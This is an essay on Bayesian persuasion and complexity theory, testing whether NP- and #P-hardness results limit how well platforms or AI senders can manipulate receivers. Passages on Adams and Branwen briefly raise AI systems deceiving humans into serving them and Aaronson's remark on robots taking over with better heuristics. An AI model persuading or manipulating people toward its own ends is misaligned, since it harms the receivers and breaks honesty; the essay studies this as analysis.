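# Does computational hardness limit what powerful algorithmic senders can achieve by persuasion?

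## The persuasion model and what it means for a problem to be hard

Bayesian persuasion is a mathematical model of influence through information. A sender knows, or can find out, something that matters to a decision that a receiver will make. The sender can influence the receiver only by choosing what she learns, not by paying or threatening her. Advertising, lobbying, courtroom argument and financial disclosure all fit this model to some degree. Dughmi, in *Algorithmic Information Structure Design* (2017), cites estimates that persuasion made up a quarter of US economic activity in 1995 and 30 percent later, though such figures depend heavily on what counts as persuasion.

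Economists asked when a sender gains from persuasion and what the best way to reveal information is. Computer scientists later asked how much computation it takes to find that best way. For many versions of the model, they proved that no efficient algorithm exists unless some widely held conjecture is false. Large platforms and capable AI systems now decide much of what people see, and these results might protect those people, since a sender can't carry out an optimal manipulation that it can't compute. Whether they do depends on what the theorems cover, and understanding that requires the model and some complexity theory.

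### States, messages and commitment

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, gave the model its standard form. The world is in one of a finite number of states. The state θ determines the facts the receiver wants to know but doesn't, such as whether a defendant is guilty. The sender and receiver share a prior μ, which assigns each state a probability. The receiver chooses an action a, which gives her a payoff r(θ, a) and the sender a payoff s(θ, a).

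Before anyone knows the state, the sender commits to a signaling scheme φ, a rule that fixes for each state the probability φ(m | θ) of each message m. Nature then draws the state, the scheme produces a message, and the receiver reads it. Because she knows the scheme, she can reason backwards from the message by Bayes' rule to a posterior, her revised probability for each state:

$$\mu(\theta \mid m) = \frac{\mu(\theta)\,\varphi(m \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \mu(\theta')\,\varphi(m \mid \theta')}$$

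The receiver takes a best response, meaning an action with the highest expected payoff under her posterior. If two actions tie, Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she takes the one the sender prefers. A message affects her choice only through the information it carries, so if a prosecutor says "guilty" in every case, the judge decides as if he had said nothing.

Commitment is a strong assumption, as Kamenica and Gentzkow admit. They point to settings that come close to it, such as schools that fix a grading policy, agencies that fix a scoring procedure for hospitals, and drug companies that must register a trial before enrolling anyone. Dughmi also defends the assumption for automated senders in particular, since a company can publish the source code of its scheme and users can audit the output over time.

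The model is also useful when the sender cannot commit. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender with commitment gains at least as much as he would in any other communication game, including games in which he may lie freely or withhold what he knows. The optimum is therefore an upper bound on what information alone can achieve. This bound holds only if receivers understand the sender's incentives and update correctly, so a sender with a gullible audience can exceed it.

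### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Kamenica and Gentzkow set the prior probability of guilt at 0.3. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) uses one third, which makes the arithmetic easier.

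Take 300 defendants, of whom 100 are guilty. If the prosecutor reveals nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If he reveals everything, she convicts the 100 guilty ones. He can do better than either. Suppose he commits to saying "guilty" for all 100 guilty defendants and for a random half of the 200 innocent ones, and "innocent" for the rest. The judge then hears "guilty" 200 times, and in 100 of those cases it is true. Her posterior on hearing it is exactly one half, the tie goes to the prosecutor, and she convicts. He obtains conviction in two thirds of all cases, where silence would have brought him none. (A prosecutor who would rather not depend on a tie says "guilty" for slightly fewer than half of the innocent and gets slightly fewer than two thirds.)

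The judge knows that only a third of the defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed his scheme to produce convictions, so she is not deceived. She still convicts two thirds of the defendants, and she is right no more often than if she had heard nothing.

The prosecutor cannot raise the conviction rate any further. Under Bayes' rule, the receiver's posteriors must average to the prior, a condition Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. A conviction requires a posterior of at least 1/2, so if convictions happen with probability p, the average posterior is at least p/2. That average must equal the prior of 1/3, so p is at most 2/3.

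The same reasoning works in general. Any scheme splits the prior into a set of posteriors that average back to it, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that every such split comes from some scheme. The sender's task is to find the split that gives him the highest expected payoff. Sometimes this requires no computation. Dughmi notes that the sender should reveal everything if the two parties' payoffs are always equal, and nothing if they always sum to zero. Computation matters in the many cases in between, where the parties' interests partly overlap and the best scheme reveals some things and obscures others.

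### One recommendation per action

Nothing so far limits the number of messages, but the sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. He can therefore avoid an unbounded search over possible sets of messages.

Suppose two messages both lead the receiver to take action a. After each of them, a gives her at least as high an expected payoff as any alternative b. If the sender replaces both with a single message, her new posterior is a weighted average of the two old ones. Expected payoffs are linear in probabilities, so the advantage of a over b is also a weighted average of its two old values, neither of which is negative. She therefore still takes a, in the same states and with the same probabilities as before, and the sender's payoff does not change. Repeating this step leaves one message per action, so each message amounts to a recommendation, such as "convict" or "acquit".

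The argument assumes that the receiver cares about average outcomes. Chen (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver*, studies a receiver, such as an operator deciding whether to trust an alert, who cares about her worst outcomes. Merging two messages can change which outcomes count as her worst, so an action that was best after each message may not be best after the merged one. Chen repairs the argument by allowing several recommendations for each action, one for each linear piece of the receiver's risk measure.

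With recommendations as messages, the sender's problem becomes a linear program, that is, the problem of maximising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. The unknowns are the probabilities φ(a | θ) of recommending action a in state θ:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \sum_{\theta}\sum_{a} \mu(\theta)\,\varphi(a \mid \theta)\,s(\theta,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{\theta} \mu(\theta)\,\varphi(a \mid \theta)\,\bigl[r(\theta,a)-r(\theta,b)\bigr] \ge 0 \quad \text{for all actions } a, b$$

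$$\sum_{a}\varphi(a \mid \theta)=1 \ \text{ for every } \theta, \qquad \varphi(a \mid \theta)\ge 0$$

The first line is the sender's expected payoff if the receiver does as he recommends. The second is the obedience constraint, which requires that the receiver do at least as well with a as with any b, averaged over the states in which she hears "take a". The last line requires the numbers to be probabilities.

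For the prosecutor, let x be the probability of recommending conviction when the defendant is guilty and y the same probability when the defendant is innocent. He maximises x/3 + 2y/3. The judge obeys "convict" only if x/3 ≥ 2y/3, so y can be at most half of x. The best choice is x = 1 and y = 1/2, which gives a value of 2/3. The obedience constraint for "acquit" then holds strictly.

### Listed states and compactly described states

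Such a program has one unknown for each pair of a state and an action, so 50 states and 10 actions give 500 unknowns, which a laptop can handle immediately. As long as somebody can list the states and their probabilities, the sender's problem is easy, and it stays easy under several changes to the model. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) uses persuasion programs of polynomial size to find the best commitment for a sender who can promise payments. Persuading Chen's cautious receiver requires a somewhat larger but still manageable program.

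The linear program becomes very large when a state combines many independent features. Suppose a seller recommends one of n products, each of a low, middling or high type. A state specifies every product's type, so there are 3^n states. With 20 products there are about 3.5 billion states, and since the seller can recommend any of the 20, the linear program has about 70 billion unknowns. With 40 products there are more than 10^19 states, but the description of the problem only doubles in length. It lists a probability, a payoff for the seller and a payoff for the buyer for each type of each product, which comes to 180 numbers for 20 products and 360 for 40. Computer scientists measure an algorithm's effort relative to the length of this description, so a program with 70 billion unknowns is far too much work for a problem described by 180 numbers.

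The size of the program does not by itself make the problem hard. Dughmi and Xu give an example with two stocks, each equally likely to be a low, moderate or high type, with short-term returns of 0, slightly more than 1, and 2 respectively. The investor wants short-term returns. The adviser wants her to choose a stock that does well in the long run, which only the moderate type does. Under full disclosure, the investor picks a high type whenever there is one, so she ends up with a moderate stock a third of the time. She does so equally often if the adviser tells her nothing. The best scheme recommends the moderate stock if exactly one of the two is moderate, and otherwise picks at random. The investor follows this advice because a moderate stock returns slightly more than an even gamble between low and high. The adviser then succeeds whenever at least one stock is moderate, which happens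 with probability 5/9.

The same idea works with 20 stocks: recommend a moderate one if there is any. This succeeds 99.97 percent of the time, against 0.03 percent under full disclosure. The adviser only has to look at the 20 stocks and name one, so he never has to solve for the 70 billion unknowns. A signaling scheme can be a procedure that takes the actual state and returns a message, rather than a table with a row for every state. Dughmi and Xu have such a procedure in mind when they ask whether a sender can carry out an optimal scheme efficiently.

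So describing the states compactly instead of listing them can make the problem hard, but does not always do so. When the problem is hard, the way the input is described is often the reason. Chen shows this within a single model. When the input lists every linear piece of the receiver's risk measure, a linear program of moderate size finds the best scheme. The problem becomes NP-hard when a short combinatorial rule generates the pieces, even with a short list of states and only two actions.

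### What "hard" means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of length n never exceeds some fixed power of n (plus a constant). P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms solve. Linear programming has polynomial-time algorithms, which is why persuasion with listed states counts as easy. Polynomial time is an imperfect measure of what is practical. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, remarks that a program needing n^100 steps could never finish even on an input of length 10.

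NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which anyone who has the right evidence can verify a "yes" in polynomial time. The textbook example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some way of setting variables true or false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "P or Q or not R". Checking a proposed setting is quick, but finding one that works may take very long because n variables allow 2^n settings. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and 3-SAT is NP-hard. When Cook wrote, most complexity theorists believed that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it, so an NP-hardness result means that no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP.

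Persuasion fits this framework when we ask whether some obedient scheme earns the sender at least a given amount. To prove this question NP-hard, a researcher shows how to translate a known hard problem into a persuasion problem. Chen's proof uses the problem of finding a clique, a group of K points in a network that are all linked to one another. The receiver's risk measure has one linear piece for each clique, so anyone who could always tell whether the sender can reach his target could also tell whether the network contains a clique of size K.

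#P-hardness concerns counting. The standard example is to compute how many settings satisfy a 3-SAT formula, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any does. Counting comes up naturally in persuasion because a sender's expected payoff is a weighted sum over all the states, and Dughmi and Xu proved that computing the best achievable payoff is #P-hard when the products are independent but not alike.

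Quasi-polynomial time, which means something like n^(log n), lies between polynomial and exponential. For n = 1,000, a cubic algorithm takes a billion steps, a quasi-polynomial one about 10^30 and an exponential one about 10^301. Dughmi mentions a quasi-polynomial method for finding nearly optimal public messages in games that come as a full table of payoffs. To rule out anything faster than quasi-polynomial, researchers have usually needed an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. One such assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as the blog Computational Complexity reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm is still much slower than polynomial, so P ≠ NP remains possible and plain NP-hardness results are unaffected.

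The difficulty of finding the best scheme would matter little if a nearly best one were easy to find. An approximation guarantee is a proven bound on how far a scheme's payoff falls short of the optimum. An additive guarantee of ε means the payoff is within ε of the optimum, usually with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A multiplicative guarantee means the payoff is at least a fixed fraction of the optimum. A prosecutor who discloses everything gets 1/3 when 2/3 was possible, an additive loss of 1/3 and a multiplicative ratio of 1/2. A small additive loss can still mean a poor ratio. If the best scheme earns only 0.01, a sender who earns nothing is within 0.01 of the optimum but has a ratio of zero. A method that can achieve any fixed additive ε above zero in polynomial time is called a polynomial-time approximation scheme, or PTAS.

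A persuasion scheme can fall short in obedience as well as in payoff. Dughmi and Xu call a scheme ε-incentive compatible if following a recommendation never leaves the receiver more than ε worse off than her best alternative would. Suppose the prosecutor says "guilty" for 60 percent of the innocent defendants instead of half. The probability of guilt after that message is then about 0.45, and a judge who convicts gives up about 0.09 relative to acquitting. If she accepts that small loss, the conviction rate rises to 73 percent, above the ceiling of two thirds, but otherwise it falls to zero. A bi-criteria guarantee allows a small loss in both obedience and payoff, and Dughmi and Xu measure the sender's payoff against the best scheme that is exactly obedient. How useful such a guarantee is to a sender depends on whether real receivers overlook small losses.

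All the hardness notions above are about the worst case. Cook defines an algorithm's running time at length n as the longest it takes on any input of that length, so a single family of awkward inputs is enough to make a problem hard. He also notes that even if P ≠ NP, every problem in NP might have a polynomial-time algorithm that works on "most" inputs. The stronger property of average-case hardness rules this out for a stated distribution of inputs, because it means that every efficient algorithm fails on a substantial share of the instances drawn from that distribution. A proof that persuasion is NP-hard constructs its instances by building a clique problem or a logical formula into the payoffs. It does not settle whether any of the instances that a shop faces when recommending products, which come from its stock and its customers, are hard.

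A hardness theorem also does not establish how large a problem must be before it becomes impractical to solve. With ten products of three types each, the linear program has 590,490 unknowns, which is still small enough for a sender to solve directly.

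## The argument that hardness protects receivers, premise by premise

A theorem that some persuasion problem is hard does not by itself protect anyone. To conclude that people are safer because senders cannot compute their best schemes, one has to accept five premises:

1. No efficient algorithm finds the best signaling scheme.
2. No efficient algorithm finds a nearly best scheme either.
3. The problems that real platforms face are among the hard ones.
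4. No other method, such as trial and error or machine learning, gets comparable results.
5. What the sender fails to gain, the receiver keeps.

If all five premises are true, people are better off facing real platforms than they would be facing a sender with unlimited computing power. Mathematicians can settle premises 1 and 2 for a given model if they assume something like P ≠ NP. Premises 3 and 4 are about platforms, so they need evidence about catalogues, customers and software. Premise 5 is about payoffs and doesn't depend on computation.

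Weaker conclusions need fewer premises. Premise 1 alone shows that no sender, however intelligent, has a fast method that always finds the best scheme. Premises 1 and 3 together imply that platforms miss the optimum at least sometimes, though perhaps only slightly. Showing that platforms fall far short requires premises 2, 3 and 4. Premise 1 then follows, because a method that always found the best scheme would also find a nearly best one. Only the claim that receivers benefit requires premise 5.

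Premise 4 is needed even though a learning system is itself an algorithm. Even if a problem is hard in the worst case, a learned sender can do well on the inputs it actually meets. A hardness theorem also assumes that the algorithm works only from a description of the problem, whereas a platform can test messages on people and observe their responses.

Whether premise 5 holds depends on what the sender does when he cannot work out the best scheme. Under the prosecutor's best scheme, the judge is right two thirds of the time. If the prosecutor discloses everything instead, he gets half as many convictions and she is always right. If he says nothing, he gets no convictions and she is still right only two thirds of the time.

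### Hardness as a limit on any intelligence

Several writers have made this argument about AI in general, and others have made it about the manipulation of elections. Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, objects that nobody can prove anything about the limits of "intelligence", because the word has no technical definition, whereas hardness does. A hardness result applies to every machine built on the principles of present computers and to every possible algorithm, including those that nobody has thought of yet, so greater cleverness does not make a problem easy if it is hard in this sense.

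Adams wants engineers to build barriers around AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do against codebreakers. He also thinks hard problems are common enough in ordinary life to constrain AI systems without such barriers. He mentions persuasion only in passing, when he complains that people who discuss superhuman AI grant it godlike computing powers and then skip ahead to questions such as whether it could deceive humans into serving it. He admits that he has no exact way of applying cryptography's guarantees to AI safety, and his main target is the call for extreme measures against AI research. But his complaint is a good objection to any scenario in which an AI system always finds the perfect message for its audience, because unless P = NP, no system could do that quickly for some versions of the persuasion problem.

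Adams gives three examples of hard problems: planning the shortest tour through a list of cities, satisfying a logical formula, and packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. Six months after he wrote, satisfying a logical formula turned out to be easier than many had assumed, when an algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). According to Computational Complexity, the algorithm decides whether a formula with n variables and clauses of fixed length has a solution, and even counts the solutions, in time of roughly 2 to the power n·log log n/√(log n). Adams's argument still holds because it requires only that P ≠ NP.

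In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expected AI to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years but doubted that its intelligence would then grow explosively, partly because of computational complexity. He acknowledged the objection that much of complexity theory concerns worst cases and that AI often uses heuristics, methods that usually work but carry no guarantee. He replied that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problem approximately. For persuasion, that is the difference between premise 1 and premise 2. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, gives a related theorem about choosing which facts to report.

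### Worst cases and the cases that arise

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen disputes the general argument, which he attributes to the writer Ramez Naam among others, that AI can't change the world much because the problems that matter are too hard. He reconstructs the reasoning as follows: most important tasks are hard, so anyone can solve only small instances of them. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger instances than its rivals, earns only slightly more by doing so, and has little effect in the long run. Branwen considers every step doubtful or false.

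He first objects that hardness proofs concern worst cases, and he uses two of Adams's own examples against the argument. People have solved tour-planning problems with as many as 85,900 cities, and programs that solve satisfiability problems are routine tools in computer security.

A formal proof can have the same gap. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) presented a proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) traces the flaw to what the proof assumes about the data. The informal claim was about how people behave in the situations they meet, but the proof allowed any distribution of situations and behaviours that a computer can sample efficiently. A learner may therefore fail on some contrived distribution and still succeed on the distribution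 of actual human behaviour.

Mathematics provides a more recent case. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, argue premise by premise that AI will not make it much easier to settle open questions. They rely mainly on the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. They concede, as a serious issue, that the questions mathematicians choose to study may be easier or harder than arbitrary ones. Their examples of open questions include the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI released a solution to Navier–Stokes in September 2026, and that in November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in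 17 million lines of computer-checked code. The impossibility theorem still holds, but it never applied to any single statement. Dean and Naibo could still reply that two famous successes do not make open questions easy in general.

A platform only needs a method that works for its own catalogue and customers.

The critics have a good answer, though it doesn't restore the original argument. In tmfi's Hacker News thread on *Complexity No Bar to AI*, one commenter distrusts anyone who calls an NP-hard problem easy "on average" without stating the distribution of instances. Likewise, nobody can justifiably call the persuasion problems that platforms face easy or hard until someone describes them. A hardness proof is also some evidence of practical difficulty, since many problems that are hard in theory are hard in practice too. Airlines, for instance, put great effort into heuristics for scheduling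 flights and probably still miss the best schedule.

Platforms also have some choice about which problems they face. Branwen points out that people often get around a hard problem by changing it, as when a warehouse paints lines on the floor so that its robots don't need to see as well as humans do. A shop that finds it too hard to persuade optimally with 40 products can display ten, and the linear program for ten products is small enough to solve. However, the best scheme for ten may earn less than the best scheme for 40.

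### Near misses

Branwen's second objection is that almost nobody needs an exact answer. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible. Finding the shortest route can take an enormous amount of computing, and a delivery company can use one that is slightly longer.

The success of approximate tour planning does not automatically carry over to persuasion. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) studies a sender who wants a receiver to take one particular action and has to present evidence for it. For some versions of this problem, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the optimum unless P = NP. *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (2019) cites a milder result for a sender who addresses many receivers with one public message. His problem has no polynomial-time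 approximation scheme unless P = NP, even if his payoff is just a weighted count of the receivers he wins over. Both results are about worst cases, so they support premise 2 but do not affect premise 3.

Adams's picture also leaves out the case in the evidence model where the receiver commits, fixing in advance how she will respond to evidence. Her problem is then intractable too, and in the worst case she cannot efficiently guarantee herself much more than half of the best achievable result. Hardness can therefore hinder receivers who are trying to defend themselves.

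### More computing power and other methods

Branwen also objects that the argument treats resources as fixed. Complexity theory deliberately ignores constant factors, such as hardware speed and code quality, and a rich company can improve both by many orders of magnitude. How much this helps depends on how fast the problem grows. In the product recommendation example with three types per product, suppose the sender's best method is to write out the whole linear program. If he can handle a million times as many unknowns as the ten-product program has, he can go from ten products to 21. A defender of the hardness argument will say that a millionfold effort added only eleven products, but Branwen would consider doubling the size of the problems one can solve a substantial advantage.

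A sender with no guaranteed method can still use one that happens to work. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a blog post that denies that complexity theory sets any practical bound on AI, lists three options: exploit a regularity in the particular instance, use a heuristic, or avoid the problem. A platform can often avoid the problem easily because, unlike the sender in the model, it can also cut a price, change a default setting or leave a competitor's product off the page.

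Another commenter in the thread that tmfi opened notes that heuristics need data, and that a fast computer cannot speed up the experiments that produce it. Particle physicists have to wait for someone to build the accelerator, however good their algorithms are. In persuasion, an experiment means showing someone a message and seeing what she does. A shop with millions of visitors can run many of these a day, but a lobbyist trying to convince one minister gets very few attempts, and the minister may remember the failures. Premise 4 could therefore be true of some senders and false of others, even if they all face the same mathematical problem.

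### When an edge over rivals is enough

Branwen also argues that an agent can beat humans reliably without performing optimally. The chess program Komodo, for example, does not play perfectly, but its rating and Magnus Carlsen's peak rating imply that it would score about 94 percent against him. If that is its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8 percent of the time. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that robots would not have to solve every NP problem quickly to take over the world, only to have better heuristics than humans.

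Suppose the best possible scheme would sell a product to 60 percent of visitors, but one platform manages only 30 percent and its rival 33, perhaps because the optimum is hard to compute. If every advertiser goes to the platform that sells more, the rival takes the whole market with a lead of three points. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (2024) shows that all competitors can face this computational difficulty. Even with only two senders, it is NP-hard for one to compute its best response to the other's scheme. The theorem also covers approximate responses, but only with errors of 1/k⁶ for k states, which is one millionth for ten states. A sender can beat its rival without that precision.

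The rivals include human persuaders. If today's advertisers and campaigners achieve a tenth of what is possible and an AI system achieves a third, people face a sender more than three times as effective as the ones they are used to, even if premises 1 and 2 are both true.

This reasoning does not apply to a platform without rivals, which loses half its potential gain if its schemes are half as good as the best. It is also weak where rewards are proportional to results. If advertisers divided their budgets according to sales, the better platform in the example would earn only a tenth more than the other. Finally, an edge is worth nothing to a sender who fails to reach a fixed threshold. For example, a campaign that needs a voter to think its claim more likely than not gains nothing by raising her belief to 40 percent, even if its opponent could only have raised it to 30.

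A sender's advantage over a rival can also come entirely at the rival's expense. If two platforms sell the same goods at the same price, a buyer loses nothing by choosing the more persuasive one, even though hardness has failed to limit that platform's market share.

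## Which persuasion problems have been proved hard

Researchers have proved versions of the protective argument's first two premises for several models of persuasion. How strongly each theorem supports the argument depends on what an algorithm would have to compute, how accurately, and on which inputs.

For the shop that recommends one of n products, Dughmi and Xu assume that the products' types are independent. If every product has the same list of types, probabilities and payoffs, an algorithm can find and run the best scheme in polynomial time. If the lists differ, as they would in any real shop, computing the seller's best expected payoff is #P-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it unless P = NP.

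### Why identical products are easier

The algorithm for identical products relies on Border's theorem about auctions. Suppose a dealer auctions one painting to two bidders, each of whom is keen with probability 1/2, and wants each keen bidder to win with probability 0.9. This is impossible because keen bidders would have to win 90 percent of all auctions, but at least one keen bidder turns up only 75 percent of the time. Border's theorem states that if no group of bidder types fails this kind of check, then some auction achieves all the dealer's winning probabilities. There can be very many groups, but a fast algorithm finds one that fails if any does. The dealer can therefore work with a short list of winning probabilities instead of the enormous number of possible combinations of bidders.

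Dughmi and Xu treat the products as bidders and the recommendation as the painting. The analogy is imperfect because a bidder cares only about whether she wins, while a buyer who hears "take product 3" also considers what this tells her about products 4 and 5, and she may not obey if the seller ignores that. When the products are identical, some best scheme treats them all alike, so the products he didn't recommend all look equally good to her, and the prior determines how good. This shortcut doesn't work when the products differ. Dughmi and Xu prove that nothing like Border's theorem can replace it unless the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes built on top of NP, collapses to a low level, which most theorists think it doesn't.

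### From coins to a shop

The proof of #P-hardness is based on a problem about coins. Someone tosses n fair coins, looks at them all, and announces "heads" or "tails", each half the time. Each coin has a target for how often the announcement should match it. The problem is to determine which lists of targets the announcer can meet.

Someone who sees two fair coins and announces heads or tails once can match each coin 75 percent of the time by announcing the shared result when the coins agree and choosing at random when they don't. Matching each coin 80 percent of the time is impossible, because the coins disagree in half of all tosses and the announcement then matches only one. With three coins, announcing the majority also matches each coin 75 percent of the time. With four, the average match rate can't exceed 68.75 percent.

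The achievable lists form a polytope, a solid with flat faces in n dimensions. A sentence is enough to define it, but that doesn't provide a quick way to tell whether a given list lies inside. To show that no quick way exists, Dughmi and Xu give each coin a weight aᵢ and ask for the announcement that maximises the weighted matches. The best rule is to add the weights of the coins showing heads, subtract the weights of the others, and announce "heads" if the result is positive. How well this rule does depends on the average size of that sum, known as the Khintchine constant:

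$$K(a)=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|a_1\theta_1+\dots+a_n\theta_n\bigr|,\qquad \theta_i=\pm1 \text{ with equal probability}$$

Gopalan, Nisan and Roughgarden had already shown that computing K(a) exactly is #P-hard. By a general result in optimisation, any efficient test for whether points lie in a polytope can be used to optimise over it efficiently. Testing whether a list of targets is achievable is therefore also #P-hard.

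The remaining step turns a list of targets into a persuasion problem. Suppose the target is 75 percent for every coin. The buyer chooses between a safe option and a set of products, one for each coin. The safe option is worth nothing to her and a tiny amount ε to the seller. A product is worth −1/2 to her if its coin shows heads and 3/2 if it shows tails, and the seller loses whatever she gains. If he tells her nothing, she picks some product and gains 1/2 on average, so he loses 1/2.

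Now suppose he recommends the safe option whenever the announcer would say "heads". Each coin then shows heads with probability 3/4, so each product is worth 3/4 × (−1/2) + 1/4 × 3/2 = 0 on average, and she is willing to take the safe option. When the announcer would say "tails", each product is worth 1 on average and she takes one. The seller gains ε half the time and loses 1 half the time, so his expected payoff is (ε − 1)/2. Dughmi and Xu show that he can get this much only if the announcer can meet the targets. In this example, the announcer can meet them with two or three products but not with four. Other targets lead to other product values. Anyone who could always compute the seller's best payoff could therefore decide which lists of targets are achievable.

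The argument works only if ε is so small that the seller never accepts a larger loss on the products in order to recommend the safe option more often. Dughmi and Xu set ε to a negative power of 2 whose exponent grows roughly as the tenth power of the number of products. In these instances a seller who reveals nothing gets −1/2, and the best possible scheme gets at most ε more. Revealing nothing is therefore optimal for every practical purpose, and the hard part is computing a difference too small to matter. The theorem doesn't support premise 2. Dughmi and Xu also give a polynomial-time method that comes within any fixed error of the optimum, if the buyer tolerates an equally small loss.

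### Computing a value and running a scheme

Even premise 1 doesn't quite follow from the theorem, which concerns the seller's best expected payoff. A shop doesn't need to know that number to recommend something to the customer who has just arrived.

Running a rule can be much easier than computing how well it does. The announcer's rule for weighted coins takes one addition or subtraction per coin, yet computing exactly how well it does is #P-hard. Similarly, in Myerson's revenue-maximising auction, the seller adjusts each bid by a formula that depends only on what he knows about that bidder, then sells to the bidder with the highest adjusted bid if it is positive. He never has to work out his expected revenue. Dughmi and Xu leave as an open problem whether a similar method exists for persuasion, one that would look at the actual products and produce the right recommendation "on the fly".

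Such a method would not contradict their theorem, because a method can be easy to run even if nobody can compute its value exactly. The seller could estimate that value by running the method on many simulated customers and averaging his payoffs, but a million simulated customers determine the average only to about three decimal places, and the proof requires far more digits.

The problem still appears to be open after more than ten years. *Persuasion by Parts* (Jia, Wang and Xu, November 2026), which studies senders who reveal independent facts separately, cites the original results but mentions neither an algorithm nor a proof that none exists. For now, we know that a shop with differing products can't compute exactly what its best scheme is worth, but not whether it can run the scheme.

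### Evidence that the sender cannot forge

The hardness results are much stronger when the sender has to use real evidence. In the model of *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, each state comes with pieces of evidence, and the sender can show only what he has. For example, a prosecutor commits in advance to which piece he will show in each kind of case, and the judge then convicts or acquits. With n kinds of case, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction 1/n^(1−ε) of the best possible conviction rate, for any ε above zero. With 1,000 kinds of case and ε = 0.1, that fraction is about 1/500.

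This is a very strong form of premise 2, and it holds even if no case has more than two pieces of evidence. The hard part is deciding which pieces of evidence should lead to a conviction. Once the prosecutor has decided that, a linear program can solve the rest of the problem.

However, the hardness disappears if the prosecutor can send one particular message in every case, such as saying nothing. An efficient algorithm then finds the exact optimum. For example, if the innocent defendants all have some evidence of their own, the prosecutor stays silent about all the guilty and equally many of the innocent, and shows evidence for the other innocent defendants. The judge convicts when the prosecutor is silent, and the prosecutor does as well as he would with no restrictions on his messages. Online shops and social networks can nearly always decline to mention something, so the hardness theorem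 applies to them only where a law or a contract forces them to show some piece of evidence.

### Senders who cannot commit

Economists call communication cheap talk when messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff, nobody can check them, and the sender has not committed to a rule. The prosecutor's best scheme fails under these conditions. When the defendant is innocent, he would rather say "guilty" every time than half the time, as the scheme requires. The judge knows this, so she ignores him. Only an equilibrium can survive, meaning that the sender always sends a message that suits him best given how the receiver responds, and the receiver responds as well as she can to what each message reveals. There is always a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them.

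*Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is NP-hard to find an equilibrium that gives the sender a payoff within a certain constant of his best equilibrium payoff. The constant in the proof is 1/113,792 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Deciding whether he can beat babbling at all is NP-complete, which means NP-hard but with answers that are easy to check. Both results hold even with a single receiver and a full list of states, a setting in which a sender with commitment can find his best strategy by solving a linear program.

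The problem is hard because of two restrictions combined. In each state, the sender can use only the messages he likes best there, and he can't do better with a new message, because the receiver wouldn't know what it meant. Linear programming can handle either restriction alone. To show that it can't handle both, Babichenko and colleagues start from a variant of 3-SAT in which the goal is to set as many variables as possible without making any clause false. Their game has a state for each clause and further states for the variables that appear in it. The sender earns a reward when he uses one message for all the states belonging to one setting of a variable. In a clause's state, he suffers a heavy loss unless he sends a message that he also uses in variable states that satisfy the clause. He can't use the same variable state both to earn the reward and to avoid the loss, so finding a good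 equilibrium amounts to finding a good setting of the variables.

The constant is so small that an algorithm that always came within 0.001 percent of the payoff range would not contradict the theorem, though Babichenko and colleagues didn't try to find the largest constant for which hardness holds. They also list easy cases. Efficient algorithms find the sender's best equilibrium if there is a small fixed number of states, if the receiver has only two actions, or if the sender's payoff depends only on what the receiver does. Provided that somebody can list the states, the second case includes a site that wants a visitor to subscribe, and the third includes a shop that earns a known margin on each product regardless of its quality.

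A platform that people don't trust to keep to a published rule faces a harder computational problem than a trusted one when there are many states and actions and its own payoff varies with the state. It is also less able to persuade, since even its best equilibrium earns no more than the best scheme with commitment. Hardness therefore adds only a little to the large limit that distrust already imposes. The platform's users don't necessarily benefit when it fails to find a good equilibrium. If it finds nothing better than babbling, they get no useful information, which is the worst equilibrium for them. A platform with gullible users doesn't need to look for an equilibrium.

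Platforms can also recover much of what they lose by lacking commitment. They can rely on reputation, because a sender who deals with the same people repeatedly has a reason to keep his messages informative, or they can produce results that others can verify. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) studies a sender who runs tests in private and shows only the results he likes. Under fairly general conditions, he does exactly as well as a sender with full commitment, even though the receiver doesn't know how many tests he was able to run.

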